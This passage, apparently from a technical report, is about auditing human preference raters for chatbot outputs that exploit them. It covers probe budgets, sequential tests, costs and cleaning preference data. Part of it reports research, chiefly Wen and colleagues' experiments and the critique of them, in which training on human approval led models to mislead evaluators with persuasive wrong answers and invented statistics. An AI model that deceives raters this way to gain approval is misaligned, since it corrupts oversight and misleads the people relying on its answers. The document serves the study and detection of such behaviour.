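The auditor could use the results to decide how to allocate further probes. If most of the correlation came from sharing a rater, the auditor could send each probe of an output to a different person. If most of it came from sharing a paraphrase, adding raters would help little, and the auditor would need more paraphrases of the output.

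## What a flag and a pool estimate cost in verdicts

In the hypothetical audit of 10,000 outputs, estimating the average shift rate accurately takes about 5,000 verdicts, while reliably flagging individual outputs takes more than 100,000. These counts assume that probes are independent and that every output already has a reference verdict, so each probe needs only one new verdict. Correlated probes would raise both counts, and collecting a separate reference verdict for each probe would roughly double them.

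### Five reports on the same 10,000 outputs

The average shift rate takes the fewest verdicts to estimate. If the auditor probes n randomly chosen outputs once each, the standard error is √(0.156 × 0.844 / n). A 95% confidence interval of ±1 percentage point requires about 5,060 verdicts, which means probing half the outputs. An interval of ±2 points requires about 1,270.

To learn whether some outputs shift more than others, the auditor has to probe each output more than once. Two probes give one pair per output, and the expected estimate of the variance in shift rates is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Four probes give six pairs per output and raise that ratio to about three, but they require 40,000 verdicts.

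Like the average, the variance is compatible with many different prevalences. If the auditor already knew both shift rates, 40,000 verdicts would estimate a prevalence of 2% with a standard error of about half a percentage point. The auditor could estimate the shift rate of exploiting outputs by writing some and probing them. A thousand verdicts would measure that rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but these outputs may not behave like natural ones.

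Flagging individual outputs takes far more verdicts than estimating the pool. To reach at least 90% precision and recall with a fixed number of probes, the auditor needs 37 probes per output and flags outputs whose verdicts change on 13 or more of them. This flags about 183 exploiting outputs and 19 ordinary ones. The sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needs far fewer probes. If the auditor flags an output when the likelihood ratio reaches 500 and clears it when the ratio falls to 0.1, ordinary outputs take about 12 probes on average and exploiting ones about 23, for a total of 124,000. Clearing an output after five unchanged verdicts in a row, instead of six, reduces the total to about 115,000 but lowers recall from 92% to 90%.

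| What the auditor reports | Probes per output | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift rate, to within one point | 1, on half the outputs | 5,000 |
| Evidence that shift rates vary | 4 | 40,000 |
| Short list confirmed on fresh probes (precision 86%, recall 18%) | 4, then 10 more for 166 outputs | 42,000 |
| List with precision and recall of at least 90%, sequential | 11.5 on average | 115,000 |
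| List with precision and recall of at least 90%, fixed | 37 | 370,000 |

The short list in the third row takes fewer verdicts in total than the sequential search, but more for each exploiting output it finds. It finds about 35, at 1,200 verdicts each, while the sequential search finds about 180 at 640 each. Even the sequential search takes more than eleven times as many verdicts as the 10,000 used to choose these outputs.

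### The gap matters more than the prevalence

These verdict counts depend on the prevalence and the gap between the two shift rates, and an auditor is unlikely to know either in advance. The next table changes one at a time, still requiring 90% precision and recall and assuming that ordinary outputs shift on 15% of probes.

| Prevalence | Exploiting shift rate | Fixed probes per output | Total verdicts, sequential |
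|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 29 | 115,000 |
| 2% | 45% | 37 | 115,000 |
| 0.2% | 45% | 49 | 115,000 |
| 2% | 60% | 17 | 55,000 |
| 2% | 30% | about 130 | 390,000 |

Halving the gap from 30 points to 15 more than triples the number of verdicts each search needs. Reducing the prevalence to a tenth raises that number by a third for the fixed search and hardly changes it for the sequential one, which uses most of its verdicts to clear ordinary outputs. The number of probes needed to clear an ordinary output depends on the gap and on how many misses the auditor will accept, not on how many exploiting outputs there are.

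Theory supports this. In the limits that Malloy and Nowak (2011) prove in *On the Limits of Sequential Testing in High Dimensions*, the required number of probes depends on the numbers of signals and candidates only through their logarithms, but it is inversely proportional to the evidence from each probe. For an ordinary output in the example, halving the gap reduces that evidence from 0.21 to 0.06 per probe.

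When the prevalence is low, the auditor needs more verdicts to find each exploiting output. With about 115,000 verdicts, the auditor finds 900 exploiting outputs at a prevalence of 10% but only 18 at 0.2%, so the number of verdicts per discovery rises from about 130 to 6,400. Low prevalence also weakens the test for variation in shift rates, because the variance is roughly the prevalence times the square of the gap. Reducing the prevalence to a tenth therefore lowers the variance more than halving the gap does.

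Real outputs will not fall neatly into two groups with one shift rate each. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines a similar problem in training, where developers label a question by whether a model's success rate on it is above or below a threshold. If most questions are far from the threshold, a few attempts at each give stable labels, but questions close to it may need many more. It therefore warns against reusing its budgets for another model or dataset, and recommends first estimating the distribution of success rates to predict how repeatable the labels will be. An auditor could likewise make a pool estimate before deciding whether to collect the verdicts needed for flags.

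### A cheap screen before the human probes

An automated screen can reduce the number of outputs people have to probe. Suppose a model reads all 10,000 outputs and shortlists 1,000, including 150 of the 200 exploiting outputs. Exploiting outputs then make up 15% of the shortlist, compared with 2% of the full set.

The shortlist contains fewer ordinary outputs that could be falsely flagged, so the auditor can accept weaker evidence for each flag. A sequential search of the shortlist needs about 11 probes for an ordinary output and 13 for an exploiting one, or about 11,000 verdicts in total. That is roughly a tenth of the verdicts needed to search every output. The final list contains about 135 exploiting outputs, which make up about 90% of its entries.

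Its recall is only 68%, however, because raters never see the 50 exploiting outputs that the screen missed. More probes on the shortlist cannot recover them. To estimate how many the screen missed, the auditor could run the sequential test on a random 1,000 of the 9,000 rejected outputs. This would take about 12,000 more verdicts, doubling the total. It would find about five exploiting outputs, enough to show that the screen misses some but too few to give more than a rough idea of how many.

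Human raters give about 11 verdicts per shortlisted output, and the screen determines the highest possible recall. If a shortlist of 3,000 contained 190 of the exploiting outputs, the search would take roughly 33,000 verdicts and find about 170 of them. An auditor who is unsure of the screen can therefore get some protection by using a longer shortlist.

The screen itself is cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28. At that rate, screening 10,000 outputs would cost $11. Chatbot answers are longer than comments, so they would cost more to screen, but even at ten times the price the screen would cost less than a few hundred human verdicts.

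The choice of screening model matters more than its price. A reward model trained on the same raters' verdicts could share their weaknesses, so it might pass the outputs that exploit them. Even with a good screen, the pool estimate requires a random sample.

### More outputs or more probes per output

For an average, an auditor should spread the budget over as many outputs as possible. Suppose the auditor buys B verdicts, with K probes on each of B/K outputs drawn at random from a large collection. The variance of the estimated average is

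(K × τ² + s²) / B,

where τ² is the variance of the shift rate between outputs and s² is the average variance of a single probe around its own output's rate. Only the first term depends on K, and it is smallest when K is 1. A second probe of the same output is partly redundant, because it says nothing about whether that output is typical.

The advantage of spreading probes over more outputs can be small. In the example, 10,000 probes of different outputs give a standard error of 0.36 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for ten probes on each of 1,000 outputs, because nearly all the outputs have the same shift rate. The advantage grows when shift rates vary more between outputs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that studies with one rating per document were consistently more likely to rank systems in the same order when repeated than studies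 with two ratings on half as many documents.

Some evaluators collect several ratings per item and keep only the majority. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves that this gives a biased estimate of how well a classifier's labels match individual raters, and that a single rater per item is best for that purpose. Taking the majority also biases the estimated rate of shifts. If the auditor probed every output three times and counted a shift only when at least two probes shifted, the estimate for the pool would be 6.8% instead of 15.6%. The majority vote removes most of the ordinary inconsistency that the pool estimate is supposed to measure.

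But one probe per output cannot measure how outputs differ. If every output shifted on 15.6% of probes, a single round would produce the same results on average as if 15.6% of outputs always shifted and the rest never did. Only the second population has unstable outputs, 1,560 of them. A second probe of each output would distinguish the two populations, because in the second the same outputs would shift both times.

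Generalizability theory is a standard method for making this choice in educational testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes its two stages. A G-study divides score variance into components, such as differences between items and between raters. A D-study then uses those components to calculate how many items and raters a target reliability requires. An auditor's pilot could serve as the G-study.

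### What published budgets buy

Several recent studies examine how to divide a fixed number of human ratings between items and raters. They use far fewer ratings than a list of flags would require because they only test which of two AI models agrees better with human judgment.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this comparison using distributions fitted to five datasets, including toxicity ratings of social media comments and safety ratings of chatbot conversations. One simulated model answered as the human raters did, and the other followed the same distribution with random noise mixed in. The researchers tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, to find the smallest budget at which the difference between the models was significant.

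The best division depended on the metric. Accuracy compares the models' most common answer with the human raters', while total variation compares the whole distribution of answers. When noise made up 30% of the second model's distribution, the smallest sufficient budgets were as follows.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings (raters per item) | Total variation: ratings (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
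| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings, usually with more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty therefore advise more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion and more items for matching a majority vote. An auditor studying variation between raters has reason to use more raters per item, but should not assume that 1,000 ratings are enough for flagging individual outputs. At 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments. The researchers also had no budget to check their results on newly collected ratings.

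Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that numerical scores required more ratings. Even with 1,000 items, their simulations needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in all, to detect a difference in average error. One likely reason is that they simulated smaller differences between the models. They also found an exception to the case for more raters. When they counted only the items on which each model did better, extra items helped more than extra raters, because small changes in an item's score rarely change which model does better on it.

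Both studies treat the ratings of different items as independent, although real raters usually judge many items. In their later study of multi-level annotator modelling, Pandita and colleagues accounted for batches of comments that shared the same raters. The number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy on the toxicity data rose from 500 to 2,500. For average error, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

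Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied direct comparisons, in which people see answers from two models and choose the better one. If they choose one model with probability 1/2 + δ, the number of judgments needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is about

2.63 / δ².

A model that wins 56% of comparisons has a δ of 0.06, and it takes about 731 judgments to detect the difference. Lee examined 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 decisive judgments, on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. Six pairs had a δ of 0.10 or less, and the median pair among those six would have needed about 506 judgments. Lee concludes that when such a comparison finds no difference, the reason is often too few judgments rather than equal models.

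Lee also asked whether it helps to test every type of prompt briefly and then spend the remaining judgments on the most informative types. When the differences between models are spread evenly over prompt types, no way of allocating judgments does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to its share. The two-stage method gave no benefit in a replay of Chatbot Arena data. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of curated questions, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

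The invented audit suits a two-stage method unusually well, because the 2% of outputs that are exploiting account for about 98% of the variance in shift rates. Real comparisons also vary in how close they are, which spreads the variance over many ordinary outputs and makes adaptive re-querying less useful. In Lee's simulations with concentrated differences, the two-stage method improved detection even though its first stage was poor at identifying the most informative types. A search can therefore strengthen a conclusion about the whole collection without reliably identifying individual outputs.

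### The price in money and time

Published prices for a single human judgment vary widely with the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, workers recruited online labelled short comments for about 8 cents each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per preference pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that human preference data costs $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, based on the cost of a 2022 crowdworker dataset.

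Time can be as much of a constraint as money. The Skywork team produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, so the last column below assumes 2,500 a week.

| Report | Verdicts | At $0.10 | At $0.70 | At $1.50 | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift rate | 5,000 | $500 | $3,500 | $7,500 | 2 |
| Flags from a screened shortlist | 11,000 | $1,100 | $7,700 | $16,500 | 4 |
| Evidence that shift rates vary | 40,000 | $4,000 | $28,000 | $60,000 | 16 |
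| Flags, sequential | 115,000 | $11,500 | $80,500 | $172,500 | 46 |
| Flags, fixed | 370,000 | $37,000 | $259,000 | $555,000 | 148 |

At the lowest price, a developer could easily afford a sequential search, but a team of that size would need most of a year to finish. By then the developer might have replaced the model that wrote the outputs. A larger team would finish sooner, but the auditor must still wait for each verdict before deciding whether to buy another.

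These prices don't cover specialists such as doctors or mathematicians. If an expert earned $60 an hour and took five minutes per verdict, each verdict would cost $5. Estimating the average shift rate would then cost about $25,000, flags from the screened shortlist $55,000, and the full sequential search $575,000.

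## Whether a shifting verdict shows that a rater was exploited

Even an auditor who measured every output's shift rate exactly would not know which outputs had exploited the raters, because the shift rate also depends on how close the comparison was. Verdicts on some exploiting outputs may also hardly ever shift.

### Close calls and stable exploits

Suppose a user asks for a lentil soup recipe and gets two answers that are about equally good. A rater with no preference picks one at random, so half of all probes produce a shift. That is higher than the 45% assumed for exploiting outputs in the invented audit, although nothing has manipulated the rater. If 490 of the 9,800 ordinary outputs (5%) were near-ties, the sequential test would flag about 470 of them, and its precision would fall from about 95% to 28%. More probes would not help, because the true shift rates of these outputs are high.

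The opposite error occurs when an exploit works every time. Suppose another user shares a plan to open a restaurant. One answer points out that the rent would exceed the expected income, and the other praises the plan as bold and well thought out. Raters choose the praise whichever answer comes first, however the instructions are worded, and again a week later. Because the verdict never shifts, the sequential test clears the output after six probes. If half of the 200 exploiting outputs were this stable, recall would fall to about 46%.

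Even a large change in a real rating is hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases in which an annotator scored an identical chatbot response inconsistently. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The classification has no category for responses that exploit the annotator, so it cannot show how often exploitation causes a shift.

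### Comparing outputs that are equally close

An auditor can reduce false flags on close calls by comparing each output with others that won by a similar margin. The auditor has to measure that margin for each rater, because a 60–40 split across the pool doesn't show how often verdicts will shift. No verdict will shift if every rater has a firm opinion, but 48% will if every rater chooses the output with a probability of 60%.

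Repeating the original presentation lets each output serve as its own control. Suppose a rater chooses the output with probability p in the original presentation and q in an altered one, independently each time. The probability that a verdict on the original differs from a verdict on the altered version is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The auditor can subtract the average shift rate from repeating each version unchanged:

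p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)]/2 = (p − q)².

For the soup recipes, p and q are both 50%, so the difference is zero and the auditor has no reason to suspect the output. Squaring the difference makes moderate effects hard to detect. If a new wording lowers the chance of choosing an output from 80% to 70%, the shift rate rises by only one percentage point, and a drop to 50% raises it by only nine.

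Exploitation can also change how close a comparison is. An answer that deserves to win 30% of the time might win 60% because it flatters the user. If the auditor compares it with answers that win 60% of the time on their merits, its shift rate may look normal.

### The direction of the shifts

Counting changes in each direction separately gives a clearer signal. The next table compares a near-tie with an output that loses much of its appeal when the auditor changes the presentation.

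| | Near-tie | Output that depends on presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, original version | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of winning, altered version | 50% | 50% |
| Wins the original, loses the altered version | 25% | 40% |
| Loses the original, wins the altered version | 25% | 10% |
| **All changes** | **50%** | **50%** |

The two outputs have the same shift rate, but the changes for the second mostly go one way. The rates of change in the two directions differ by p − q, which is 30 percentage points here, while the same effect adds nine points to the shift rate.

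The auditor needs fresh verdicts on both versions to measure shifts in both directions. In the invented audit, every output had already won its comparison, so every reference verdict favoured it and any shift went against it. The shifts would look one-sided even if the two outputs were nearly tied.

A real difference between the two directions shows that the presentation affected the verdict, but the effect may be legitimate. If a clearer wording of the question reveals that one answer missed the point, raters should change their minds.

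Inconsistent raters can also tend to give higher or lower ratings than consistent ones. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. This does not show which half was right. Part of the gap could come from the scale, because an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to change.

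### Removing the suspected feature

Reordering and rewording the instructions cannot expose the flattering restaurant answer, because every version still contains the praise. The auditor has to write a version that gives the same advice without the praise. Suppose raters choose the original 95% of the time and the plain version 55% of the time. Two verdicts on the original would then differ 9.5% of the time, while a verdict on the original would differ from one on the plain version about 46% of the time.

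This kind of probe works only if the auditor guesses the right feature. An auditor who removes flattery will not discover that raters were impressed by confident language or a long list of references. The edit also has to leave the answer's quality unchanged, and whether it does can be debatable. For example, some encouragement may be part of a good answer to a nervous beginner.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, shows one way to check whether an edit changes an answer's quality. Human raters assessed answers whose length or tone the researchers had changed, as well as answers with identical text but a new marker attached. The researchers used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test could miss a difference if there were too few ratings. An equivalence test supports a claim of equal quality only if the data rule out an average difference of a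 set size, here 0.30 points or more in either direction. The altered answers passed on every dimension of quality the raters assessed.

An auditor of human raters cannot rely on this check alone. If ordinary raters score both versions equally, the feature probably does not influence them much, so it is a poor candidate for an exploit. If they score the versions differently, the reason could be a difference in quality or an exploit. To tell which, the auditor needs a separate measure of quality, such as checkable facts or the judgment of experts with plenty of time.

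Some exploits have no obvious feature to remove. The reading model that Wen and colleagues trained sometimes supported wrong answers with invented statistics. To test the effect of an invented statistic, an auditor would first have to discover that it was false, and would then have found the problem without measuring any shift in the rater's verdict.

### Raters who consistently apply a different criterion

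Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect raters who consistently apply a different criterion from the one the developer intended. When asked which answer is more helpful, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. The rater who values emotional support may give the same verdict each time, whatever order the answers appear in. If the developer wanted accurate information, that rater will keep approving warm answers that contain little of it. This looks like a stable exploit, although the answers gave the rater what they were looking for.

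In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, five people judged 73 responses and treated refusing a request and not flattering the user as almost the same thing. For an AI judge, the two were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. The evidence is weak because the human panel was small and not independent, and the study does not settle whether raters should separate the two.

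To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion and using differential item functioning analysis. This method from educational and psychological testing looks for items that one group treats differently from another even when the groups are otherwise similar. Both approaches provide information about the raters but do not identify which individual outputs exploit them.

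A preference can also have bad effects even when the rater has made no mistake. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers also carried a bias. They found that training on preferences for those answers amplified the bias.

### Which report suffers more

Close calls are a bigger problem for flags than for pool estimates. An auditor who flags one of the soup recipes falsely claims that it exploited the rater. Reporting that raters changed 15.6% of their verdicts involves no claim about the cause. The figure describes the raters' sensitivity to repetition, order or wording, and it is correct whether the changes came from close calls, carelessness or manipulation.

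The auditor could also be more cautious by calling flagged verdicts unstable and asking an expert to review them. The expert would see two equally good recipes and dismiss the flag. This makes false flags less harmful, but the audit still misses exploits that produce stable verdicts, because the auditor never sends those outputs to the expert.

Stable exploits can also make a pool estimate misleading. If flattery raises a rater's chance of choosing an answer from 75% to 95%, the shift rate on plain repetition falls from 37.5% to 9.5%. Raters who have become easier to flatter would therefore look more reliable. An estimate of how many outputs exploit raters has the same weakness as flags, because it also assumes that verdicts on those outputs shift more often.

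A better pool estimate would measure the effect of one feature. An auditor could take 1,000 flattering answers, remove the praise and show the two versions to different raters. If approval fell by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points, the auditor could conclude that praise influences this pool. Someone might still argue that the praise had made the answers better, but they would be disputing the effect of one feature rather than hundreds of individual accusations.

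### Whether training produces outputs that mislead raters

An audit for outputs that exploit raters is only worthwhile if such outputs exist. Discussions of whether they do often start with the 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues, because those experiments tested real people. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. 35 evaluators then decided which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests.

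Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one based on general chatbot preferences and one based on human judgments of similar arguments. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that evaluators usually wrote.

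| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators do not seem to have become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, versus 540). In the reading task, they marked more wrong answers as correct with complete confidence. Such confident mistakes might be stable, but the experiment cannot show this because each evaluator saw a question only once.

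In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue that much of this effect may come from faults in the training set-up. In the reading task, the software cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, while a persuasive argument could still earn a high score. In the programming task, the software also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

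Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with general preferences. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy remained near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

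Missing text therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the original result. The new model or the new prompts must also have mattered.

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately used flawed rewards, because human judges with limited time cannot check a long text either. They said they had neither trained nor prompted the model to deceive anyone. They also noted that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, but accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

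Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, so the evidence that people accepted more wrong answers from these trained models stands. How often ordinary training produces such a model is in doubt. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on user feedback has already had this effect in deployed products. None of this work gives an auditor a figure for how common the effect is.

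### A test with planted exploits

An auditor could test validity directly by planting outputs with known exploits among controls of equal quality and counting how many the audit flags. One version of the test would work as follows:

1. Choose questions that experts can settle, and write a mediocre answer to each. Add flattery, false confidence or invented evidence to some of these answers. Keep 200 that a separate group of raters prefers to a better rival.
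2. For controls, take 800 mediocre answers without these additions and pair them with rivals that are worse still. Choose the rivals so that raters prefer the controls about as often as they prefer the planted exploits.
3. Add 200 near-ties, which are pairs that the experts cannot separate.
4. Run the audit without telling the auditor which outputs are which. Report recall for each kind of exploit, and report false flags separately for the controls and the near-ties.

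At the invented audit's shift rates, this would take roughly 18,000 verdicts. The standard error of overall recall would be at most 3.5 percentage points. False flags are harder to rule out. Even if the audit flagged none of the 800 controls, the actual rate of false flags could plausibly be as high as 0.4%, enough for about 37 among 9,800 ordinary outputs.

A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that runs this test on human raters. *EduPanel* (2026) comes close in one respect. Twelve experts scored teaching videos with help from an AI judge. The researchers secretly replaced 26 of the AI's scores with errors and compared these with 80 correct scores. This tests whether experts notice errors, but not whether changes in their verdicts would reveal the errors they miss.

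The closest design uses AI models as the judges. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment proposals from published machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one planted flaw. The median edit changed 2% of the text. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to choose the sounder proposal each time. The researchers used the 1,858 pairs left after they removed easier ones.

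Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. So it changed its choice on about 46% of pairs and preferred the flawed proposal in both orders on about 11%. Reversing the order overturned about two thirds of its wrong choices and about a third of its right ones. An auditor who flagged every choice that changed would miss about a third of the wrong choices, and half of the flags would be on right ones.

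When verdicts changed with the order of the proposals, the judges were usually not guessing between two they found equal. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its reasoning in that order identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, as graded by another model. Judges also tended to favour flawed proposals that seemed more specific, transparent or conventional, even when the added detail was itself the flaw. An auditor could not remove that appeal without also correcting the proposal.

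The study also shows how hard it is to plant a flaw that everyone accepts. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid. Among reviewed pairs that three leading models had all failed, only 66% were valid, compared with 93% of those that at least two had solved. In most disputed cases, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that the change clearly made the experiment worse. A test on human raters would need the same kind of review. Without it, some of the exploits that the audit seemed to miss would really be close calls.

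Planted exploits may also differ from the ones that training produces. The auditor could therefore include wrong answers that a model gave before and after training, using questions with known correct answers, as Wen and colleagues did. If raters accepted more of the wrong answers from after training, but their verdicts on those answers shifted no more often than on the controls, the audit would have missed the outputs it was meant to find.

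## What reward-model training can do with flags and with pool estimates

A developer with a list of flagged verdicts can change how training treats them. With only a pool estimate, the developer has to change something that applies to many verdicts, such as the training loss, the weight of each rater or the way raters work. Researchers have tried most of these changes, but none of the training experiments below used the results of an invariance audit.

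### Four ways to treat a flagged verdict

Suppose raters preferred answer A to answer B, and the auditor flags A as an exploiting output. The developer has four options:

- Drop the verdict. If the flag is wrong, training loses one good verdict.
- Flip the verdict, so that B becomes the recorded winner. If the flag is wrong, a bad verdict replaces a good one.
- Relabel the pair by asking someone to judge it again. If the flag is wrong, the developer has paid for an unnecessary verdict, and the new judge may make a mistake that the old one did not.
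- Down-weight the verdict, so that it counts for less in training. A wrong flag wastes part of a good verdict, and a correct flag leaves part of a bad one in place.

The best option depends on the quality of the list. In the invented audit, probing every output once gave 1,560 flags, of which 90 were correct. A sequential search with 90% precision and recall gives 200 flags, of which 180 are correct. The next table assumes that every exploiting output beat a better rival and that all other verdicts are right. It also assumes that experts relabel pairs correctly 95% of the time and that down-weighting halves a verdict's weight.

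| Treatment | Wrong labels after one probe per output | Wrong labels after a sequential search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Drop | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Flip | 15.8% | 0.4% |
| Relabel | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Halve the weight | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Dropping flagged verdicts lowers the share of wrong labels whenever those verdicts are wrong more often than the others. With the poor list, it also discards 1,470 correct verdicts, about 15% of the data. Flipping flagged verdicts lowers the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flags are correct. Having experts relabel the verdicts flagged by the poor list removes few errors, because the experts are wrong 5% of the time and only 5.8% of those verdicts were wrong to begin with.

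Flipping a verdict also assumes that B is better than A, which is a stronger assumption than the table suggests. A correct flag means that A won through features unrelated to quality, but B may be no better. In that case the developer should drop the verdict, since either label would teach the reward model a preference with no basis.

### Experiments on cleaning preference data

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) gives the broadest comparison of dropping and flipping, testing 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. After each cleaning, Yeh and Li trained the language model Llama 3 8B by direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. They then used an independent reward model to score the trained model's answers.

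Some methods used GPT-4o or reward models to find pairs in which the rejected answer looked better. Others used automatic measures, such as prompt complexity. The most reliable method used a committee of six public reward models and dropped a pair when more than half scored the rejected answer higher. The table compares average scores for this method and for GPT-4o as a single judge.

| Cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
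|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee majority, drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Yeh and Li tested a dropping and a flipping version of each of five methods on the four datasets, which gives 20 comparisons. Dropping scored higher than flipping in 16 of them. Compared with no cleaning, flipping did worse in 17 cases and dropping did worse in seven.

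To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had marked as unreliable. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Flipping the label on such a pair does not help, because the fault is in the prompt. Some of the marked pairs had correct labels, and flipping those labels made them wrong.

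Dropping more pairs did not always help. Yeh and Li report that dropping 20–30% of pairs works best, but their results vary by dataset. On UltraFeedback, one method dropped the pairs with the smallest reward difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The score was 4.11 with the original data and 3.99 with 10% of pairs dropped, and it fell steadily to 3.73 with 40% dropped.

These scores do not show the precision or recall of the flags, because nobody knows which labels in the four datasets are wrong. A method could score well by removing dull prompts while finding few verdicts that exploited a rater.

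The team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* combined model judgments with new human ones. Its method resembles adaptive re-querying, but it uses a reward model's mistakes where an auditor would use shifts. Each of eight rounds has these steps:

1. Train a reward model and test it on pairs that people have labelled under a strict protocol.
2. For every test pair, look for similar pairs in a large unverified pool. Take eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer. If it gave the right answer a probability p above one half, take 8(1 − p), rounded up. A probability of 60% leads to four new pairs, and 90% leads to one.
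3. Ask a group of language models to relabel the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

In the team's first round, relabelling by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human labelling raised it by 2.3. Language models given human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than those without. These comparisons do not show how much the error-driven choice of pairs contributed.

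A further experiment varied the help that human annotators received.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and other tools, under the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Sending a flagged pair back to ordinary raters under the original conditions is close to the version that gained 0.4 points. It is better to have flagged pairs relabelled by raters with more time, information and expertise.

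The Skywork team also had more success with flipping labels than Yeh and Li did. When it reversed the labels on pairs its checks had rejected and added those pairs to the training data, the average score of its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Human labels had guided the checks, so these flips were probably more accurate than flips based on an unguided model. Part of the gain may have come from having more data.

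Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used the reward model's internal activity to search for suspect pairs. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents that activity with a small number of active features, here out of 16,384. Many such features correspond to a recognisable theme, such as discriminatory content. The researchers found features whose activity differed greatly between preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate how closely each related to safety, and kept 32.

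Shi and colleagues then used these features to score each pair on how much safer the preferred answer looked than the rejected one. They dropped the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. Dropping 4% raised the larger model's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 94.9% to 96.5%, compared with 94.3% when they dropped the same number at random. The smaller model improved from 92.3% to 94.2%. Dropping up to 10% brought no further gain.

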